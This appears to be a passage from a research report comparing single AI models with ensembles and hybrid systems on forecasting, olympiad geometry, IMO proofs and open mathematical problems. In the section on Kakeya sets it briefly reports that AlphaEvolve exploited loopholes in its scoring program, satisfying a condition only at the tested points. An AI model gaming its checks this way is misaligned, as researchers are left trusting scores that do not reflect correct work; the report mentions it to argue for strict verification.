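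|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Using several agents improved financial analysis because they could study regulatory filings, news and other material at the same time. Crafting, however, involves steps that must happen in order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Coordination used up budget that the agents needed for the task.

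On software repair, all four teams did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. On command-line tasks, the separate workers did 2% better and the coordinated team did 19% worse. These two results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

Coordination took more turns even where it helped. Teams whose members worked separately used 58% more turns than a single agent, debating teams 263% more, coordinated teams 285% more and the combined design 515% more. Reviewing limited the damage from mistakes. Separate workers multiplied errors 17-fold and coordinated teams about fourfold, by a measure based on how much extra work the errors caused. The effect on final results was far smaller, with failure rates between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

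The study's most useful finding for forecasters is that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, the benefit of adding copies will disappear from each type of task as single agents improve. However, extra agents helped slightly on office tasks, where a single agent already solved 63%, and the statistical model behind the finding explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The averages also don't show whether the best team beat the best single agent.

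Fewer experiments compare copies of one model with groups of different models while holding the rest of the system fixed. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes one in which discussion between agents made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models but not in groups of copies. The experiment did not measure whether the different models made different errors, so the reason for the gain is uncertain.

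### When mixing helps

Mixing is most likely to beat repeated sampling when the models are about equally good. Chen tested this on MMLU-Pro with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated samples of the best model and 0.42 between answers from different models. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the data, and the mix was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points.

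On MATH-500, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Processing the MMLU-Pro answers differently also gave a smaller gain that could have been chance. Chen considers the effect supported in one setting but not yet established.

Li and colleagues found that a small difference in quality can cancel the benefit of combining models. They fused 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on the general knowledge test, then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate, raised the score by about 2%, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5% less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5%. Across roughly 70 mixtures per test, both quality and diversity improved the result, but a typical difference in quality mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in diversity.

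Even when two models are of similar quality, combining their answers does not always beat using several answers from one of them. When Li and colleagues fused three answers from Qwen2-7B with three from Llama-3.1-8B, the mixture scored 70.7%. Fusing six answers from Qwen2-7B scored 69.0%, but fusing six from Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were more useful for fusion, although the two models were almost equally accurate alone. A developer would have to test fusion with each model's answers separately before concluding that the mixture helped.

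A much weaker source can still help if a program learns how far to trust it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when a language model's forecast f can improve an existing forecast g, such as a market price. The adjusted forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from g towards f:

adjusted forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Let A be the average of (f − g)², which measures how much the two forecasts differ. Let M be the average of (f − g)(g − y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. M is negative when f tends to differ from g in the direction of y. The best λ is −M/A, which lowers the average squared error by M²/A.

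For example, suppose a market gives 70% to every event in a large set. The model gives 50% to half of the events, of which 65% happen, and 90% to the rest, of which 75% happen. The market is off by 5 points in each half and the model by 15. A is 0.04 and M is −0.01, so λ is one quarter. Moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's gives 65% and 75%, which match the observed rates. An equal-weight average would give 60% and 80%, which is no better than the market alone.

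Tiwari and colleagues combined forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 resolved questions. The best language model alone had 25% more squared error than the existing forecasts. Adding the four models' forecasts, using learned weights for the combination, still reduced the error of the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models made their forecasts after the events, although the questions dated from at least a month after each model's training data ended.

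The benefit also depended on the models working independently. When they saw the existing forecast before making their own, their contribution to it fell by about half. The gains were larger for markets or crowds with few participants, perhaps because those forecasts had left more information unused.

*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped language models by how they reasoned on unrelated tasks, then used the groups to build pools of models for forecasting. The make-up of a pool could matter more than its size. Pools that represented each main style of reasoning were a better choice than pools of the most dissimilar models, which did not consistently improve the forecasts.

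## Hybrid systems in geometry: a language model with a symbolic engine

In theory, a neural network and a symbolic program should share fewer weaknesses than two language models do. Geometry is a good test of this because researchers have tried the components, separately and in combination, on the same problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students.

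### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which joins a language model to a symbolic deduction engine. One part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" to all the facts known so far. The other part writes equalities between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them together to find new equalities. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new.

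Many olympiad proofs depend on an auxiliary point, one that the problem does not mention. The engine cannot add points, and there are infinitely many to choose from, so the language model proposes one when the engine gets stuck. The engine then tries again with the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal or the search hits its limit of 16 rounds.

Suppose that AB = AC in a triangle ABC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's proof goes as follows:

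1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.
4. B, D and C lie on one line, so these are also the angles of the original triangle.

The language model learned from the engine's output to propose points. Trinh and colleagues drew random diagrams, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Whenever a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not need, they treated that auxiliary point as an example of a useful construction. This gave them 100 million theorems, about 9 million with auxiliary points, without any human proofs.

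### What each part could do alone

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems set since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Language model alone (GPT-4) | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average IMO gold medallist would have solved about 25.9 problems. The symbolic engine alone solved 14 and GPT-4 alone solved none, so picking the better of the two for each problem would still have solved only 14. The combined system solved 11 more, which is a joint gain because neither part could solve them alone.

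GPT-4 is only a stand-in for AlphaGeometry's own language model, but later evidence suggests that AlphaGeometry's model would also have failed alone. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) asked the next generation of these models for whole proofs. Most of the steps looked valid, but the models could not complete a proof.

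The table also compares three sources of points for the same engine. AlphaGeometry's model let the engine solve 11 more problems, the hand-written rules four more, and GPT-4 one more. Trinh and colleagues ran the rules on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to give them the same amount of computing as AlphaGeometry. The specialised training therefore mattered a great deal in 2024. Training on the engine's deductions also helped, since a version trained only on proofs with auxiliary points solved fewer problems (21).

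On 231 mostly easier problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the hand-written rules solved 92.2%. The difference was about 6 percentage points, compared with 23 on the IMO problems, so the language model helped more on the harder problems.

### Adding Wu's algebraic method

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, uses coordinates instead of geometric rules. If B is at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y) in the example above, the condition AB = AC becomes 4x − 4 = 0, and the angles at B and C are equal if y(2 − 2x) = 0. Since y(2 − 2x) is 4x − 4 multiplied by −y/2, it is zero whenever 4x − 4 is zero. This proves the theorem without an auxiliary point.

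For harder problems, the method rearranges the conditions so that each introduces one new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each condition in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems, the best result before AlphaGeometry. When Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran it again for *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, it solved 15. On a laptop, it solved 14 of these in less than five seconds each and the other in three minutes. It could not attempt four of the 30 problems because the software could not express them. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) object that Wu's method uses too much time and memory and that its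 proofs hold little interest for human readers.

AlphaGeometry solved 10 more problems than the best earlier method, not 15 more as the published record suggested. A forecaster relying on that record would have started from too low a score, because nobody had tested the earlier method carefully enough.

Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method in parallel with the engine and, separately, with AlphaGeometry. Each run stopped as soon as either program solved the problem. Their reported totals imply the following overlaps.

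| | Engine and Wu's method | AlphaGeometry and Wu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 8 | 13 |
| Only the engine or AlphaGeometry solves | 6 | 12 |
| Only Wu's method solves | 7 | 2 |
| Neither solves | 9 | 3 |
| Union coverage | 21 | 27 |

The two problems in the right-hand column that only Wu's method solved were the second part of Problem 1 from 2008 and Problem 3 from 2021. The three that neither solved were Problem 6 from 2008, Problem 6 from 2011 and Problem 2 from 2019, according to the list of AlphaGeometry's failures in *Newclid* (2024), which presents an open-source replacement for the program.

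These pools needed no router because each program either produces a proof or fails. Running both therefore solves every problem that either can solve, so the realised share of union coverage is 100%. The errors of the engine and Wu's method were also only weakly correlated, at about 0.13, compared with the 0.46 that Chen measured between language models from different providers. The 0.13 is based on 30 problems, which are too few for a precise estimate.

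The correlation between AlphaGeometry and Wu's method was even lower, at about 0.09, but pooling them added only two problems, compared with six from pooling the engine and Wu's method. AlphaGeometry had left only five problems unsolved, so even a method with very different weaknesses could add little.

The overlaps also show how much of AlphaGeometry's gain depended on its language model. AlphaGeometry runs its symbolic engine first, so it solves everything the engine can. Of the 11 problems the language model added, Wu's method could already solve five. Neither symbolic method could solve the other six at the time.

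The combination of AlphaGeometry and Wu's method, which Sinha and colleagues published in April 2024, held the record for at most eight months. In December, Zhang and colleagues published TongGeometry, another pairing of neural models with a symbolic engine, which solved all 30 problems.

### What changed in AlphaGeometry2

The formal language of the first AlphaGeometry could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues extended it to include moving points, linear equations between lengths or angles, problems that require finding a value, and diagrams in which a point must meet three or more conditions. This raised coverage to 88%. The remaining problems involve inequalities, solid geometry, nonlinear equations or an unspecified number of points.

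The symbolic engine was also rebuilt, which cut the time it takes to run out of deductions from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 on 25 problems that it cannot solve alone. The new engine can also prove that two points with different names are the same point. Suppose the task is to show that lines a and b cross on a circle. The language model can propose a new point where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that this point also lies on line b, it must be the crossing point. The old engine could not use this method, however good the model's suggestions were.

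The new language models use Google's Gemini architecture and were trained on about 300 million theorems. Before proposing a point, they receive a list of the engine's deductions so far. Several searches run at once with different models and settings, and each saves the facts it proves about the original problem in a shared database.

Together, these changes raised the solve rate from 54% to 84% on a set of 50 problems. Chervonyi and colleagues made the set from 45 IMO problems by splitting some into parts.

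| | Original 30 problems | Other 20 problems | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry2, one search | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry2, several searches | 30 | 12 | 42 |

Most of the improvement came from better components. Ten of the 15 additional problems solved are outside the original 30. The main obstacle to solving problems outside that set was that AlphaGeometry's language could not express most of them. Running several searches with different models accounts for four of the 15.

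Those four problems probably reflect variety more than extra computing, because enlarging a single search solved no more problems. Chervonyi and colleagues also trained one model that started from general mathematical text and another that could see the diagram. On its own, neither beat the existing models, but both improved the joint result by suggesting slightly different points. A stricter test would have been to run several searches with copies of one model.

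The gain from pairing a language model with a symbolic engine grew as the parts improved. In the first version, the engine solved 14 problems alone, and the language model added 13. In the second, the engine solved 16 alone, and the language model added 22 with one search or 26 with several. The engine's weak step is proposing points, and a faster engine is no better at that, so improving the engine did not reduce the gain from the language model.

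But the language model's suggestions were often poor. AlphaGeometry2 solved 26 problems that needed auxiliary points. When the language model gave only its most likely answer, the system solved two of them. With 32 varied answers it solved nine, and with a full search, in which later suggestions build on earlier ones, it solved 22. Much of the system's strength therefore came from testing many suggestions quickly, as expected from the arithmetic of proposers and checkers.

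### General language models as the partner

By late 2025 the language model no longer needed hundreds of millions of geometry examples. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a solver called InternGeometry from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using only 13,000 training examples. With up to 256 attempts per problem, it solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2.

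InternGeometry's language model suggests points and can also propose intermediate claims, which the engine tries to prove. The model reads the engine's output before choosing its next step, and an attempt can include 200 such exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues let the model add only points, the score fell from 44 to 35. When they stopped condensing the history of earlier exchanges, it fell to 20. Changing how the two parts exchanged information therefore changed the score by far more than the gaps between the leading solvers.

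Combining AlphaGeometry2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry would have gained very little. Seed-Geometry, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes, solved 43 of the 50 problems. According to Zhao and colleagues' problem-by-problem results, InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry2 did, and Seed-Geometry solved only one that InternGeometry missed. Together, the three solved 45. All three use the same kind of engine, and most of the problems InternGeometry missed involve calculations that such engines cannot handle.

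In *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a general language model worked without a specialised geometry engine, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind had used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO because Lean's library lacked the concepts needed even to state many such problems, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

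MechGeo's language model plans the proof and turns selected steps into polynomial equations. If Lean cannot prove one of these equations by itself, an algebra program looks for multipliers like the −y/2 in the isosceles example, and Lean checks the result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as the prover, MechGeo proved 29 of 43 past IMO problems as first translated into Lean. It showed that the other 14 translations were false, usually because they left out a condition that a human reader would assume, such as that a parallelogram is not flat. After experts corrected them, MechGeo proved all 14. It also proved the geometry problem from the 2026 IMO.

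Shen and colleagues measured what the symbolic tools contributed by removing them from a version that used a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 231 statements.

| Version of MechGeo | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without algebra tools | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Lean's algebra tools only | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with all tools | 73 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with all tools | 175 |

The tools nearly quadrupled the weaker model's score, but switching to the stronger model added more problems to the score than the tools had. GPT-5.6-Sol also disproved 45 of the statements, so it settled all but 11. Shen and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6-Sol without the tools, so it is unclear how much a strong model still gains from them.

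MechGeo is also close to being a single system, because its algebra program is more like a calculator than a second solver. In 2024 the symbolic engine alone could solve almost half of the original 30 problems, while the language model alone could solve none. By 2026 the language model was directing the whole proof.

### Solvers without a neural network

The strongest evidence that a symbolic engine does not need a neural network is HAGeo, a solver that replaces the language model with a short list of rules. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. HAGeo calculates the coordinates of every point in a diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds such points in six rounds, then runs the engine. If that fails,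 it starts again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times.

On the original 30 problems, the engine alone solved 15, the engine with randomly chosen points solved 25, and HAGeo solved 28. Duan and colleagues count AlphaGeometry's score as 24, because its published proof of Problem 1 from 2020 assumes without justification that three points lie on one line. If they are right, AlphaGeometry and Wu's method solved 26 problems between them instead of 27, unless Wu's method also solved Problem 1.

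They also collected 409 olympiad problems that people had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 5 | 183 | 57 | 75 | 116 |
| 5 and above | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The two systems used different engines, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neural versus random suggestions. HAGeo's engine ran about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could handle two names for one point. Duan and colleagues also gave AlphaGeometry a narrower and shallower search than Trinh and colleagues had used, so that it would fit on one machine with a 90-minute limit. The original comparison is still the better test of the language model, because it used the same engine throughout, which solved 25 problems with the language model and 18 with hand-written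 rules.

Both results make sense if speed can make up for poor suggestions. A slow engine needs good suggestions because it can test only a few, while a fast one can test enough to succeed even when many are bad. The engine did need something to propose points, since it solved only half of the problems alone, but random choice accounted for 10 of the 13 problems that HAGeo added. The neural network was therefore only one way to reach AlphaGeometry's score.

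By publication dates, AlphaGeometry led solvers without a neural network by almost two years, from January 2024 to December 2025. That gap probably overstates how hard it was to match. Using random points required no new idea, and Sinha and colleagues had already suggested in April 2024 that purely traditional methods might overtake AlphaGeometry. Some of the delay may have occurred because few people were working on symbolic solvers after a neural one had succeeded.

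The case for a neural partner is stronger on the hardest problems. HAGeo's score of 28 is below the 30 that AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry reached, and Duan and colleagues give no score for the larger set of 50. On the hardest problems in their own collection, quadrupling the number of attempts raised HAGeo's score only from 6 to 9 out of 65. They compared HAGeo with the first AlphaGeometry on these problems but not with AlphaGeometry2, so the test doesn't show whether a better neural partner would solve the ones that rules and speed can't.

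## Hybrid systems in proof: from the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad to research problems

Only one or two of the six problems at a typical IMO are geometry, so a geometry solver alone has little chance of a medal. In July 2024, Google DeepMind paired AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which proves theorems in other subjects, and tested both on that month's contest.

### Adding up the 2024 score

Each IMO problem is worth 7 points. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved one, for 28 points out of 42. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the proofs for Google DeepMind by the contest's rules.

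| | Problems solved | Points | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2 | 4 (geometry) | 7 | none |
| AlphaProof | 1 and 6 (algebra), 2 (number theory) | 21 | bronze |
| Both | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 28 | silver |

The official medal boundaries in the IMO's *Results* were 16 points for bronze, 22 for silver and 29 for gold. AlphaProof alone, with 21 points, was therefore one point short of silver, and the pair, with 28, was one point short of gold. A New Zealand contestant with 21 points received bronze and two with 22 received silver, according to the New Zealand Maths Olympiad's *2024 IMO Results*. A British contestant with 28 received silver, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024).

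This was selection by subject, since neither system helped with the other's proofs and anyone who reads a problem can tell whether it is about geometry. The best single system solved three problems. Union coverage was four and the pair solved four, so the realised share was 100%. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so the joint failure rate was one third.

Whether the extra seven points look like a jump depends on the medal boundaries. Under the boundaries of the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025, going from 21 points to 28 would have improved the result by one grade in 21 contests and by two grades, from bronze to gold, in 2011. In the other four, both scores would have earned silver. Boundaries vary with the difficulty of the problems, so 28 points is a greater achievement in some years than in others. But a forecaster who tracks medals could see a large jump or no change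 when the gain is one problem.

The systems would have had to solve a fifth problem to reach the 29 points needed for gold. They produce either a complete proof or nothing, so their scores move in steps of seven, and they could not have gained the one missing point through partial credit.

The pair also relied on human experts, who translated every problem into a formal language by hand, and on a third AI system, the general language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three problems that AlphaProof solved, worth 21 points in total, all ask for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions with this property", and a proof in Lean can't begin without a proposed answer. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and worked on the rest.

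AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation, but AlphaProof took two to three days on each of the three problems it solved. One of those was Problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The two systems would have solved only the geometry problem in the time contestants get, which is two sessions of four and a half hours.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

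A Lean proof is a series of moves. At each point Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved, and the user types a command, called a tactic, that changes one or the other. When nothing remains, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole proof. In AlphaProof, a neural network and a search program take the user's place. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", they could proceed as follows:

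1. Lean displays the known fact "P and Q" and the goal "Q and P".
2. The network suggests several tactics. One of them splits the goal into two smaller goals, "Q" and "P".
3. The search tries the suggestions in Lean, discards any that cause an error and continues from the most promising result. If it follows the split, it must prove both parts.
4. Each part follows from the known fact in one more move, and the kernel accepts the proof.

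The network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more a proof will need, which lets the search spend less time on approaches that look long. When a goal splits into parts, the estimate for the whole is the estimate for its longest part. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that this encourages the network to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

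AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 single steps from human-written Lean proofs. It gained most of its skill from later practice. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean had checked. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of any statement.

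AlphaProof keeps learning while it works on a hard problem. It generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, practises on them and returns to the original. This process took days in 2024. The next table gives the share of past competition problems solved with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in North America.

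| Average computing per problem | IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computing grows 360,000-fold, while the share of IMO problems solved less than doubles. Adding AlphaGeometry2, which needed seconds, solved one more problem with far less computing.

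AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems also varied by subject. With practice on variants, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems, 72.6% of the algebra and 20.3% of the combinatorics. At those rates it would solve about 2.6 of the five non-geometry problems in 2024. AlphaGeometry2 had solved 83% of past IMO geometry problems, which brings the expected total to about 3.4. The two systems solved four, which was slightly more than expected but not surprising. Someone who knew their success rates in each subject could have roughly predicted this result, but Google DeepMind had not published AlphaProof's rates at the time.

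### Single models reach gold

A year later, two single models did better than the pair. OpenAI's experimental language model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, exactly the gold threshold that year. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* says that both solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that AI systems had never crossed the gold threshold before.

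These models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, so nobody had to translate the problems for them. OpenAI's model worked without the internet, code or other tools, and three former IMO medallists marked its proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The IMO's own markers graded the proofs from Google's model. One of the five problems they solved was in geometry, which had needed a specialist system in 2024.

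Google DeepMind announced the pair's score on 25 July 2024, so the pair's lead over a single model was at most 12 months. The lead may have been shorter, because the contest takes place once a year and a single model could have reached that level between contests. Google DeepMind had also used the 2024 problems to test a system that reasons in ordinary language, and called the results promising but gave no score.

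Tests of other models show that the pair led publicly known models by at least eight months. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that in March 2025 no model did well at first on that year's US olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model released before the 2025 IMO, fully solved one of the six problems when graders took the best of four attempts. The pair was therefore still ahead of every released model when the two experimental models overtook it.

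AlphaGeometry2 accounts for little of the pair's lead over general language models. A forecast made in July 2024 from AlphaProof alone would have started at 21 points, only seven below the pair's score. A forecast based on general language models would have been further off, since they were far below 21. AlphaProof was ahead of them because it could practise on millions of statements that Lean checked.

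### Formal provers and the 2026 Olympiad

Formal provers also improved quickly. The company Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam's time limit. AlphaProof had solved 56% of a set of earlier Putnam problems, using 500 TPU-days per problem.

Gavin Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of agents and repeats the company's conclusion that a prover does not need a geometry engine. The company's example is a problem about circumcentres, the centres of circles through a triangle's corners. One problem is weak evidence, but it is consistent with MechGeo's later success at proving IMO geometry in Lean. If the conclusion is right, the split between prover and geometry engine that produced the 2024 score lasted about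 17 months among formal systems.

At the 2026 IMO, single models achieved perfect scores, so combining them with other systems could not have raised their results. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that the Chinese social media company scored 42 out of 42 with dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that Huawei's system also had a perfect score, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI, and by Das's count all four scored 42.

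### Three systems on one research problem

Research problems, unlike Olympiad problems, are not guaranteed to have a short solution. Solving one often means finding an object, proving that it has the right properties and checking the proof. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave these steps to three Google DeepMind systems.

They looked in spaces with finitely many points for the smallest Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. For example, in a three-by-three grid where a line that leaves one edge comes back at the opposite edge, lines have four possible directions, and the smallest Kakeya set has seven of the nine points. The same question makes sense for a grid with p points on each side, where p is any prime, and in any number of dimensions.

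The work went through the systems in this order:

1. AlphaEvolve searched for a construction. A language model rewrote short programs that build Kakeya sets, another program scored the sets on many large primes, and the best-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round.
2. Deep Think, which works in ordinary language, derived a formula for the size of the sets and proved it.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
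4. AlphaProof turned Deep Think's proof into a Lean proof.

In three dimensions the whole chain worked. One of the constructions covers primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points. Mathematicians already knew of sets with the same first two terms, so only the later terms are an improvement.

The last step failed in four dimensions because AlphaProof could not handle Deep Think's proof, which used elliptic curves. Lean's main library has to contain the concepts a proof uses, and even the successful proof, though long, was fairly elementary. The four-dimensional formula was also approximate, so the researchers could not test it against exact sizes. They checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand. A pipeline needs every step to work. The final handoff worked in one case but had almost no chance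 in the next two, because AlphaProof was weak at that step.

This is the clearest example so far of separate AI systems producing a research result that none of them produced alone. AlphaEvolve does not write proofs, and AlphaProof has to be given a statement to prove. But Georgiev and colleagues did not report giving the whole problem to Deep Think, so nobody knows how much better it was to divide the work than to use the best single system.

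On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found much better sets once the researchers told it what size was possible. On another problem, Terence Tao, one of the researchers, simplified AlphaEvolve's construction by hand and obtained a better one. Georgiev and colleagues thought that combining human expertise with AlphaEvolve gave the best results overall.

Their experiments also provide some evidence that mixing language models in one search can help. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas are usually worse but add variety. Poor ideas do little harm when a program tests every attempt, as with the random points in geometry. On a harder problem, though, a cheap model alone could not find the most elaborate constructions.

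The scoring program has to be strict, because AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes. For instance, when the scorer tested a condition only at separate points, AlphaEvolve's program could satisfy it there but not in between. Lean's kernel is a much safer check, but it can only check a finished formal proof, so it could not have guided the search for small sets.

### Language models and provers on Erdős problems

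The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. They have become a popular test for AI. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved some of them, but according to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed. This literature search was still useful. Later claims came with Lean proofs and papers that people had checked.

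In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, together resolved Erdős Problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro worked out an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle produced the Lean proof. The combination helped because general language models at the time could suggest plausible arguments for hard problems but often made mistakes, while formal provers made no mistakes but produced fewer ideas. The two systems could exchange several attempts, and Lean rejected the bad ones.

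Even then, a second AI system was not always necessary. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved an Erdős problem that carried a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. They steered the model, so the work combined people, one AI system and a proof checker.

Formal provers can also work without a general model. Axiom's researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). It has sometimes proved an open research problem in about 24 hours. Human mathematicians then write the explanation that journals expect.

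### The single-model results of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a single unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture. It concerned the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within weeks Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, had guided another OpenAI model to a complete Lean proof of the counterexample.

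In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and OpenAI published the results with Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* put it at about $2,000 for all ten. Willison added that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success, so the ten results don't show how often the model succeeds.

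In October OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model, about 45% of which included Lean code. After that release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. They are experts in Lean, which makes their judgement of formal proof more credible.

In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, under which every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted the proof of one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

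Judging by publication dates, the three-system pipeline of November 2025 led single models by about nine months, if the ten results of August 2026 count as single-model work from idea to checked proof. This estimate is weaker than the one for the Olympiad. The true lead could be longer, because the pipeline was running before publication, or shorter, because a single model may have been able to do the same work before August. The problems also differed. The pipeline improved the smaller terms of a known formula, while mathematicians had failed for years to solve Astra's ten problems, so the single model had probably passed the pipeline's level some time before August.

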